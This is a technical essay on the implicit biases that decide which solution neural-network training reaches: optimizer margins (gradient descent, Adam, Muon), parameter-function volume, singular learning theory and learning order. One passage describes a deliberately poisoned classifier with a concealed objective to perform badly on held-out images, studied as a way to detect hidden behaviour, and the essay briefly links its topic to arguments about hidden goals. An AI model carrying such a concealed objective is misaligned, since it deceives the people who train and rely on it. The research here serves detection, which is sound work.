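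Most modern networks are not homogeneous, for example because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to many of these networks, including ones with common smooth activations such as GELU and SwiGLU. The loss must first fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. The limiting margin problem then involves only the part of the output that grows fastest with the weights. In one of the paper's two-layer examples, doubling the weights doubles the residual part and quadruples the rest, so the residual part drops out of the problem, although it can matter a great deal at the weight sizes that training reaches. The theorem does not cover standard transformers because it excludes normalization layers and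 softmax attention.

### Two perfect classifiers that disagree

Suppose every training input is its label times (2, 1, 1, 1). The first feature is strong and the other three are weak, but any one of the four is enough to classify all the data. Multiplying each input by its label gives the same vector, x = (2, 1, 1, 1), for every example.

As in regression on a single example, gradient descent from zero moves only along x, here (2, 1, 1, 1), the direction with the largest l2 margin. Sign descent again ends with equal weights, (1, 1, 1, 1). This direction has the largest l-infinity margin, meaning the highest score possible when no weight may exceed a fixed size. Coordinate descent again uses only the strongest feature and ends at (1, 0, 0, 0), the direction with the largest l1 margin.

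All three classifiers are perfect on the training data. They differ on the input (2, −1, −1, −1), in which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other:

| Update rule | Margin it maximizes | Weights | Score on (2, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | l1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +2 |
| Gradient descent | l2 | (2, 1, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Sign descent | l-infinity | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −1 |

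Gradient descent and sign descent disagree in more cases when one feature is stronger. With one feature of strength s and k features of strength 1, the conflicting input scores s² − k under the l2 weights and s − k under the l-infinity weights. If s = 10, the two methods disagree for any k from 11 to 99.

### Which margin Adam maximizes

Adam, from which AdamW derives, also takes steps that resemble sign descent. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million epochs on a small dataset and found that it did not converge to the maximum l2-margin separator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam reaches the maximum l-infinity margin on linearly separable data if the step size shrinks to zero slowly enough.

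That proof leaves out a small constant, ε. Adam divides each slope by a running measure of its size plus ε, which prevents division by zero. The standard value of ε in PyTorch, a common software library, is 10⁻⁸. On separable data, the slopes shrink toward zero and eventually become much smaller than ε. Adam then divides every slope by nearly the same number, so it behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a different step size, and its limit is the l2 separator after all.

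Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this change takes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the updates come to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln 1/ε)². The classifier still has nearly the maximum l-infinity margin at that point, because its weights are already large and grow only logarithmically from then on. The number of steps needed to get close to the maximum l2 margin grows like a power of 1/ε, or exponentially in such a power if the step size shrinks like 1/t.

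The experiments used datasets of 64 examples with 128 features. With ε at 10⁻¹¹, the updates eventually differed from a rescaled gradient by only about 6%, but 83% of the gap in l2 margin between the best l-infinity solution and the l2 optimum still remained. Accuracy on new data can rise or fall during this late move toward the l2 optimum, depending on the data.

In the four-feature problem, Adam starts with equal weights and must eventually change its decision on the conflicting input. With ε at 10⁻⁸ and momentum ignored, we calculate that this change happens when the loss has fallen to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. At a constant step size of 0.001, that would take tens of trillions of steps. The l2 result is correct in the limit, but the l-infinity margin is a much better guide to what Adam does on this problem in any feasible run.

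Batch size can also change which separator an optimizer selects. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam without ε converges to the l2 separator when it processes one example at a time. On other datasets, this per-sample version maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum (sign descent with momentum) converges to the l-infinity separator at any batch size. Large training runs use batches between one example and the whole dataset, so these results do not settle which margin applies to them.

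### Which margin Muon maximizes

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices that some developers use to train large language models. In its idealized form, it replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix with 1, so the weights grow equally fast in all the directions the gradient contains. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyzes this form, which maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

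The version of Muon used in practice only approximates the replacement, by applying a polynomial five times, and it also adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ to the gradient's norm before dividing the gradient by it. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification this version ends at the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm, which is the l2 norm of the matrix entries. This happens because, as with Adam, the update is almost exactly proportional to the gradient once the gradient is far smaller than the constant.

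Their simplest case is a matrix version of the four-feature problem. Every input, multiplied by its label, is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution weights the two entries 2 to 1, and the spectral solution weights them equally. Removing the constant alone does not produce the spectral solution, because with the standard polynomial and five rounds, the stronger entry ends up with between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weight of the weaker one. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and letting the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of training time.

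Here too, a normal run may end long before it reaches the limit. The standard polynomial, applied five times, multiplies very small singular values by about 485, so Muon behaves like gradient descent only once the gradient is well below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, smaller constants delayed the move toward the Frobenius solution.

For deep networks, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved that steepest descent in any norm starts to increase the corresponding margin once a homogeneous network fits its training data. Any limit is again only a KKT point. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to Adam, where the norm is l-infinity, and to idealized Muon, where it is the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assumed infinitely small steps, a shrinking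 learning rate and weights that converge in direction. They left out Adam's ε, arguing that it is usually negligible in practice, and the time scales that Fan and Szepesvári found for linear classifiers support that choice.

### One feature or many, and when

For a linear classifier, margin theorems predict how training distributes weight across features. An l1 bias concentrates the weight on the strongest feature, an l2 bias weights features in proportion to their strength, and an l-infinity bias spreads the weight evenly. The last two claims are exact only in problems as simple as the one above, because features that vary from example to example also affect the margin. A feature's strength depends on its units, so doubling a feature's values makes it twice as strong.

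An l2 bias does not inherently favor using one feature over using many, because rotating the data rotates the solution with it. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, studied two clusters of examples with equal noise in every feature. Their error bound depends on the feature strengths only through the sum of their squares, so it is the same for one feature of strength 10 as for a hundred of strength 1. They also showed that if the number of features is large enough compared with the square of the number of examples, the maximum-margin classifier is very likely to be the minimum-norm solution that fits the labels exactly, which is also the predictor that regression selects.

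In networks, the relevant norm is that of the weights, and what it implies for the input features depends on the architecture. Maximizing the l2 margin in the weights maximizes the linear predictor's l2 margin in a fully connected linear network, but its l1 margin in a two-layer diagonal one. Gradient descent on the four-feature problem therefore ends with (2, 1, 1, 1) in the first network and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the second. For nonlinear networks, no general rule converts a margin in the weights into a margin of the predictor. Soudry and colleagues add that many different nonlinear networks can share the same maximum margin, so some further bias must determine which one training selects.

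The starting weights also affect the result of any finite training run. The diagonal network from the section on regression, with coefficients uᵢ² − vᵢ² and all weights starting at α, is an example. When it is trained on the four-feature problem until the loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, the strong feature's coefficient is 2.0 times that of each weak one if α = 10, as in the l2 solution. The ratio is 3.2 if α = 1 and about 346 if α = 0.01. All three runs have the same limit, in which the weak features have no share of the weight, but only the run with α = 0.01 is close to it at this loss.

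Even with a linear classifier, gradient descent can take very long to reach the limiting prediction. Suppose it starts at (0, 1, 1, 1), which already classifies every training example correctly with a loss of 0.05 and gives the conflicting input a score of −3. The limit theorem guarantees that this score eventually becomes positive, but at a step size of 1 that takes almost 4 billion steps.

In networks the margin also grows slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits, and after 10,000 epochs its normalized margin was only about 0.00018. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

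Language-model pre-training does not separate its data, because the same text can continue in different ways, and it usually includes weight decay, which stops the weights from growing forever. The optimizer's preference for a particular norm can persist under these conditions. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof that AdamW, again without ε, can converge only to KKT points of the loss under a limit on the l-infinity norm of the weights. In the four-feature problem, minimizing the loss under such a limit again gives four equal weights, whereas gradient descent with weight decay gives weights proportional to (2, 1, 1, 1). The two classifiers therefore differ at finite weights, even if the loss never approaches zero.

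## The view that the mapping from weights to functions selects

The choice of optimizer may matter much less than these examples suggest. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute nearly the same function, almost any search for a good fit will end at that function, and switching from SGD to Adam or Muon will change the result only slightly. The function that training selects would then depend mainly on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

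Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, built this view around the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A function's volume is its share of weight space under the initialization distribution, which is the probability that a randomly initialized network computes it.

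For a single unit with two inputs, we can calculate every volume exactly. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, and draw w₁, w₂ and b from the same bell curve centered on zero. There are 16 possible tables of outputs, so equal shares would be 6.25% each. The actual shares are very uneven:

| Function | Share of weight space |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.7% each |
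| Copy or negate one input (4 functions) | 4.8% each |
| Treat one input pair differently from the other three (8 functions) | 1.5% to 4.2% each |
| XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) and its negation | 0% |

Suppose the training data are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), all labeled 0. The two functions that fit are "always 0" and AND, which outputs 1 only for (1, 1) and has a share of 1.5%. A guess-and-check learner, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data, would end at "always 0" about 95% of the time, even though it takes no gradient steps and both functions fit the data equally well.

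### Why common functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues offered a general reason to expect such a preference in large networks. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all of f's outputs. A program that prints 128 zeros can be very short, but for most tables of 128 coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the table itself.

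Their argument applies a bound that holds for many kinds of input-output mapping,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the volume of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling on a function's volume by a constant factor.

The bound comes from an idea in data compression. An efficient code assigns a function with probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the initialization distribution can reconstruct this code, so those two facts and the codeword fully describe the function. The two facts take few bits to state, even for a network with millions of weights, because they don't include the weights. A function with a large volume must therefore have a short description.

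The bound does not prove that networks are biased, since a mapping that gave every function the same tiny volume would also satisfy it. It also allows a simple function to be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they used Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, which measures how much new material a compression algorithm finds in the table of outputs.

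Every common function had low complexity. The volume of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one should appear in about 1% of draws. If this pattern holds for all functions, volumes span 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample was large enough to confirm it over only about the top ten. The shape and spread of the weight distribution made little difference.

For image classifiers, they estimated volumes with a Gaussian process, which gives the joint distribution of a very wide network's outputs when its weights are random. As they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the probability that a random network would produce the resulting labels fell by many orders of magnitude. So when a function that generalizes is available, random weights produce it far more often than one that memorizes.

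A theorem from learning theory converts such probabilities into guarantees. Let P be the probability that a random network fits all m training labels. If a learner uses guess and check, then with confidence 1 − δ its expected error rate ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For a convolutional network and 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the guaranteed error rate was at most 13.4%, and the rate measured after ordinary training was 2.3%. The guarantee implies a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than the average probability of a labeling of 10,000 images, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee was 48.5%, barely better than guessing between two classes, while the measured error was 32.0%.

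The guarantee covers SGD only if SGD chooses roughly at random among the weights with zero training error. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this informally, and their comparisons of trained and randomly drawn small networks roughly supported it. They also pointed to earlier findings that full-batch gradient descent and SGD differ by at most a few percentage points in accuracy, and that even methods without gradients produce networks that generalize. They attribute those few points to the optimizer and the rest to the parameter-function map.

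### What happens when the bias is weaker

Those measurements show that networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalize, but not that the bias causes the generalization. To test the connection, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, needed networks with a weaker bias, so they replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. A wider spread of random weights makes the outputs of tanh networks chaotic and weakens their preference for simple functions, while it barely changes that preference in ReLU networks.

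Each network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs, and was trained on 64 of the 128 input settings until it made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training labels perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with a weight spread of 1 generalized well, while those with a spread of 8 did much worse and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

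Even with the weaker bias at a weight spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as common as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a volume proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total share. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this even distribution at a weight spread of 1. If volumes instead fall like 2^(−0.8K), the total share at complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions 100 bits more complex are collectively about a million times as common.

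They also discarded every function above a complexity ceiling. When they raised the ceiling past the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. This helps explain how a network can represent almost any function without overfitting, because training rarely reaches the complex ones.

On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, a wider weight spread again made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate. But training also started from the more widely spread weights. In diagonal linear networks, larger starting weights change which solution gradient descent reaches, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a change in the optimizer's bias rather than in the volumes.

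Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalize at all. They expect SGD to add useful biases, especially by learning features, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimizer's biases. So even proponents of this view expect the optimizer to strongly influence which function is learned in the systems that matter most in arguments about hidden goals.

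### The odds of drawing a trained language model

Counting random draws of weights cannot measure the volume of a language model, because no draw would ever come close to such a model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started at the trained weights and measured the surrounding region in which the network behaves almost identically. They compared predictions by KL divergence, the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities. They moved in a random direction until the divergence reached 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), recorded the distance r, and repeated this for many directions. In N dimensions, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N. To get a probability, they also weighted each point by how likely the initialization distribution is to produce it.

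The exponent N makes this very difficult. If N is 31 million, a direction in which the region extends just 1% farther contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average. A random sample almost always misses the longest directions, so the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore used Adam's records of past slopes to find flatter directions, sampled those more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling. The corrected estimator is right on average and never negative, so it rarely overshoots by a large factor, and a higher estimate is normally a better one.

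For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is equivalent to a description length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight by our calculation. Computers ordinarily store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Either the true probability is much higher than the estimate, or the initialization distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values.

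On the volume view, selection depends on how the volumes of rival networks compare, so a tiny probability is no objection to it. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way and a "poisoned" version with an extra objective that made it perform badly on certain held-out images. Both reached low training loss. The poisoned network had the larger volume early in training, but its volume fell below the other's at around step 30,000, when its performance on new images also began to deteriorate, and it ended with the smaller volume. The difference in volume was visible even on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect hidden behavior.

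This comparison shows that a solution that generalizes badly can have a small volume, but it doesn't show that the small volume is why training normally doesn't reach it. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training draws networks in exact proportion to volume and fit, is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches, while the optimizer affects where in that region it ends. They also suggest that Adam often generalizes worse than SGD because it partly cancels the advantage of large-volume functions, which would mean that the effect of volume depends on the optimizer.

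### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that links the volume around a solution to the probability of selecting it. The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all weight settings. To get the posterior after n examples, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average log loss, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

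In the region around a solution with loss L, settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the posterior weight. The region's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n), where V(ε) is the prior volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of L. This weight depends on how quickly V(ε) shrinks as ε does. In general, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

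If the loss is w² for a single weight, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With d weights that each affect the loss in this way, λ = d/2. Classical statistics assumes this case, where the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single best setting at the bottom. Neural networks are singular, meaning that their best settings form curves or surfaces, which often cross. λ is then smaller than d/2.

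The coin predictor with p = sigmoid(a × b) is singular. If the coin is fair, every setting with a × b = 0 is optimal, so the solutions form two crossing lines, and the extra loss nearby is about a²b²/8. If a and b range from −1 to 1, the settings with a²b² below 0.0001 fill 5.6% of the square. If the loss were a² + b², which has a single best point, the settings below 0.0001 would fill 0.008%. As the threshold shrinks, the fraction filled scales as the threshold to the power 1/2 for the crossing lines, apart from a logarithmic factor, and to the power 1 for the point.

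Setting ε = 1/n gives the main result:

posterior weight ≈ exp(−nL) × n^(−λ).

Suppose that n = 10,000 and that two solutions have equal loss but their values of λ differ by 3. The posterior favors the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, by a factor of 10,000³, or 10¹². If its loss were higher by Δ per example, this factor would be multiplied by exp(−10,000Δ). The simpler solution would still be favored if 10,000Δ were less than 3 ln 10,000, or about 27.6, which means a Δ below about 0.0028.

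With a million examples, the advantage at equal loss grows to 10¹⁸, but the largest difference in loss that it can outweigh shrinks to about 0.00004. More data therefore strengthens the preference among solutions with equal loss, but also allows a smaller difference in loss to override it.

The same coefficient determines how well the Bayesian learner predicts. Levine explains that if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected extra loss on new data is about λ/n. Raising λ by 3 therefore adds about 0.0003 to the loss per example when n is 10,000. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates on those that predict best.

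This theorem is about Bayesian posteriors, not SGD. It holds for large n and leaves out constant factors, which could matter when n is modest. A Bayesian learner weighs all settings at once, whereas SGD follows one path and stops. According to Levine, whether the theory also predicts what SGD selects is an open question. Researchers can measure the local learning coefficient, which is λ in the neighborhood of a trained network. They run noisy gradient descent around the trained weights and record the average rise in loss, which is greater when λ is larger.

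Volume and the learning coefficient are related but not interchangeable. When Scherlis and Belrose varied their limit on the divergence, the volume around Pythia 31M scaled with an exponent close to half the number of weights, as expected for a network that is not singular. Measured local learning coefficients fall below that value. They suggest two possible reasons for the difference: they held the network's predictions fixed rather than its training loss, and their Gaussian prior limits how much flat directions can add to the volume. A low λ also does not guarantee that a network does what its developers intended. Levine notes that the theory does not rule out a solution that uses a shortcut and fails outside the training distribution.

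### Simple in which language?

Lempel-Ziv complexity, volume and the learning coefficient are all called simplicity, though they measure different things. Description length has a further problem, because it depends on the language used. A random-looking table is simple in a language that has a one-symbol name for it.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply with the invariance theorem. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, answers that for any particular object, the choice of language can make the difference arbitrarily large. The functions in the Boolean experiments need at most about 128 bits, but a translator between two ordinary programming languages is much longer than that, so the theorem can't be used to determine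 which of these functions is simpler.

Volume also depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the two-input example, AND has a share of 1.5%. If we swap 0 and 1 in the inputs, the same rule becomes "output 1 only for (0, 0)", whose share is 4.2%. The odds in favor of "always 0" then fall from 19:1 to less than 7:1. A function that is short to describe in English therefore does not necessarily have a large volume.

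Sterkenburg adds that any predictor has a simplicity bias in some language. Given any set of probabilities, one can assign each function a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the function's probability, which makes the likely functions "simple" by definition. The claim that training favors simple functions is therefore informative only if the measure of simplicity is chosen independently of those probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues did choose theirs independently, and they got similar results with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, so their finding holds as a fact about networks. Sterkenburg objects to the further step of treating this bias as an approximation of a universal preference for simplicity that needs no justification of its own.

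Even a real bias toward simplicity does not by itself explain good generalization. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) contrasts this bias with classical learning theory, which proves that a learner generalizes reliably if it chooses from a class of functions with limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. This guarantee depends on the capacity of the class, not the simplicity of its members, so it also holds for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but as a class they have infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function.

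The guarantee that Valle Pérez and colleagues used comes closest, but it is strong only when random networks are fairly likely to produce the training labels. It therefore depends on the network's bias matching the data. In the two-input example, if the true function is AND, the preference for "always 0" gives the wrong answer for (1, 1) 95% of the time. The measurements on images show that the match exists for those datasets, but not why. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the match reflects something deep about the structure of the natural world. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that assumption is too strong to explain much. They suggest that part of the answer may be how people collect and organize data, which could make simple patterns easier to find.

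## The view that the order of learning selects

On this view, what a network learns early determines which solution training reaches. Gradient descent updates the weights using the slope of the loss at their current values, without comparing finished solutions. Networks learn some patterns much faster than others, and once the fast ones have brought the loss close to its minimum, little slope remains to move the weights elsewhere. A function can therefore fill a large share of weight space and still not be what training produces, if gradient descent reaches another adequate solution first.

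### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated the timing for two-layer linear networks. The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights keep the patterns separate, the network represents each pattern by a product u = ab, with one weight from each layer. Gradient flow on the squared error then gives

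da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. Integrating from a starting value u₀ to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the pattern:

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀), or about (1/2s) ln(s/u₀) when u₀ is small.

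Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes ln(3,999)/8 = 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 takes ln(999)/2 = 3.45. If the data contain both, training goes as follows:

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.3 |
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.8% | 2.5 |
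| 1.61 | 99% | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 5.2% | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.001 |

The loss barely moves at first, then drops, stalls just below 0.5, and drops again. At time 2 the network has learned the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one.

The order comes from multiplying weights across layers. A one-layer network trained on the same data would follow du/dt = s − u and half learn both patterns at the same time, t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

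In this example the order does not change the final result, because the loss reaches zero only when the network has learned both patterns. The order would matter if training stopped early, or if learning the first pattern made the second unnecessary. The latter happened in the diagonal networks with tiny starting weights, where the weight on one input grew fast enough to fit the data almost alone.

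### Plateaus in other architectures

The stall in the table occurs near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. At this saddle, the network is the best one that represents only one pattern. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove more generally that the best solution of a narrow network remains a point of zero slope in any wider network of the same type, for example with the extra units' weights set to zero. From small starting weights, training can therefore pass from one saddle to the next, bringing one or a few more units into use each time. A unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head (a part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens).

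In linear networks, the delays come from the data, since stronger patterns grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, they come from the starting weights, because each head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its own size. Under the rule dv/dt = v², for example, a head that starts at 0.0008 is still at about 0.004 when one that starts at 0.001 reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that giving all patterns equal strength removes the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortens them in attention. Adding heads also shortens the plateaus, while widening a linear network has little effect.

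Their analysis of the training path covers only two-layer networks, though they saw similar stages in simulations of deeper ones. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, for deep ReLU networks with small starting weights, the best direction for leaving the first saddle is close to low rank in the deeper layers. Large random starting weights shorten or remove the plateaus, and tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Since standard initializations are not especially small, real networks may learn in a less strict order than these models.

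### Different things called simplicity bias

For Zhang and colleagues, a simple solution is one that needs few units. Other researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for different orderings:

| Learned earlier | Learned later | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | High frequencies | sin(x) before sin(50x) |
| Functions of few input directions | Functions of many | x₁ before a rule that also needs x₂ and x₃ |
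| Low-order statistics | High-order statistics | The average brightness of each pixel before the way pixels vary together |
| Linear functions | Nonlinear functions | A straight decision boundary before a bent one |

These orderings can conflict. The function sin(50x₁) depends on one input direction but has a high frequency. XOR depends on only two inputs, but it has no linear part, and the average input is the same in both classes. Evidence for one kind of simplicity bias is therefore not necessarily evidence for another.

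Design choices also affect these biases. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that a forecasting model largely missed the high-frequency part of a signal when it read its input in blocks of 16 time steps. Smaller blocks let the model capture more.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* studies functions that depend on only a few of their many inputs. It connects the order of learning to the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The paper conjectures that, with d inputs, SGD needs time of about d^max(leap, 2), and proves a version of this for some two-layer networks. For 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000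 for the first function and a million for the second. Both functions depend on the same three inputs, but only the first has simpler parts that training can learn along the way.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) provides evidence for the statistical ordering, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends it to transformers. For the linear ordering, *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which networks trained with SGD first made nearly the same predictions as the best linear predictor and only later used more complex features.

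### When an easy feature is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when an easy feature and a hard one predict the label equally well. Their synthetic inputs had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every input. Along the first coordinate, the two classes lay on opposite sides of zero, so one threshold separated them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

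After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke their connection to the label. They then measured how well the network ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the easy feature lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the hard features at once left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 hard features and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Without the easy feature in the data, the same kinds of network learned the hard ones and reached 100% accuracy, so neither their size nor the amount of data had prevented them from doing so before.

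Image classifiers behaved the same way. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shrinking gradients explain much of this. As in the maximum-margin analysis, an example influences the gradient less as its score m for the correct class rises. For the logistic loss, the influence is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), whichever feature produced the score. Once the easy feature has raised the score to 5, the signal for learning the hard feature is about 75 times weaker than at the start.

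Networks also learn the hard feature more slowly at first. Shah and colleagues proved this for a version with three bands, in which one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or 1. This feature averages zero in both classes, so it gives a network with small random weights almost no gradient, while the linear feature gives a steady one. Their theorem uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once the score passes 1, and by then the weights on the banded feature have hardly moved. Under the logistic loss the gradient never reaches zero, so the margin theorems allow later changes, but these can take extremely long.

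But a vanishing gradient does not explain everything. In another experiment, the easy feature predicted only 95% of labels, while each hard feature, now with seven bands, predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the easy feature and scored about 95% on new data. Yet they fitted more than 98% of the training examples, more than the easy feature alone allowed, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions. Some gradient remained, but it came from a small part of the data, perhaps too small to teach the seven-band pattern.

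A network can learn something about a feature even if its output ignores it. Vasudeva and colleagues used similar digit-and-photograph images in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Networks trained with SGD were right less than 1% of the time on the worst group of images in which digit and photograph disagreed. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the worst-group accuracy to 71%, so the earlier layers had evidently learned to tell cars from trucks to some extent.

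Training can also move away from the first solution that fits the data. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network memorizes its training data and much later switches to a rule that generalizes. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks that learn division modulo 97 from 30% of the cases. Weak pressures such as weight decay or gradient noise can keep moving the weights after the loss has become small.

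### When more data changes the chosen feature

The amount of training data can also determine whether a network uses an easy feature or a hard one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a trained network as the predictor that gives the shortest total description of the training labels. The total has two parts: the bits needed to describe the predictor, and the bits needed to correct its errors. The first part is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples, N. A complex predictor becomes the better choice when

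N > (extra bits to describe it) / (bits it saves per example).

In Shah's noisy data, the easy feature carries no information about the label for 10% of examples, so ignoring the hard features adds 0.1 bits per example to the description of the labels. If a hard feature took 2,000 more bits to describe, learning it would shorten the total description only with more than 20,000 examples. If both features predict perfectly, learning the hard one saves no bits however many examples there are, which agrees with Shah's main result.

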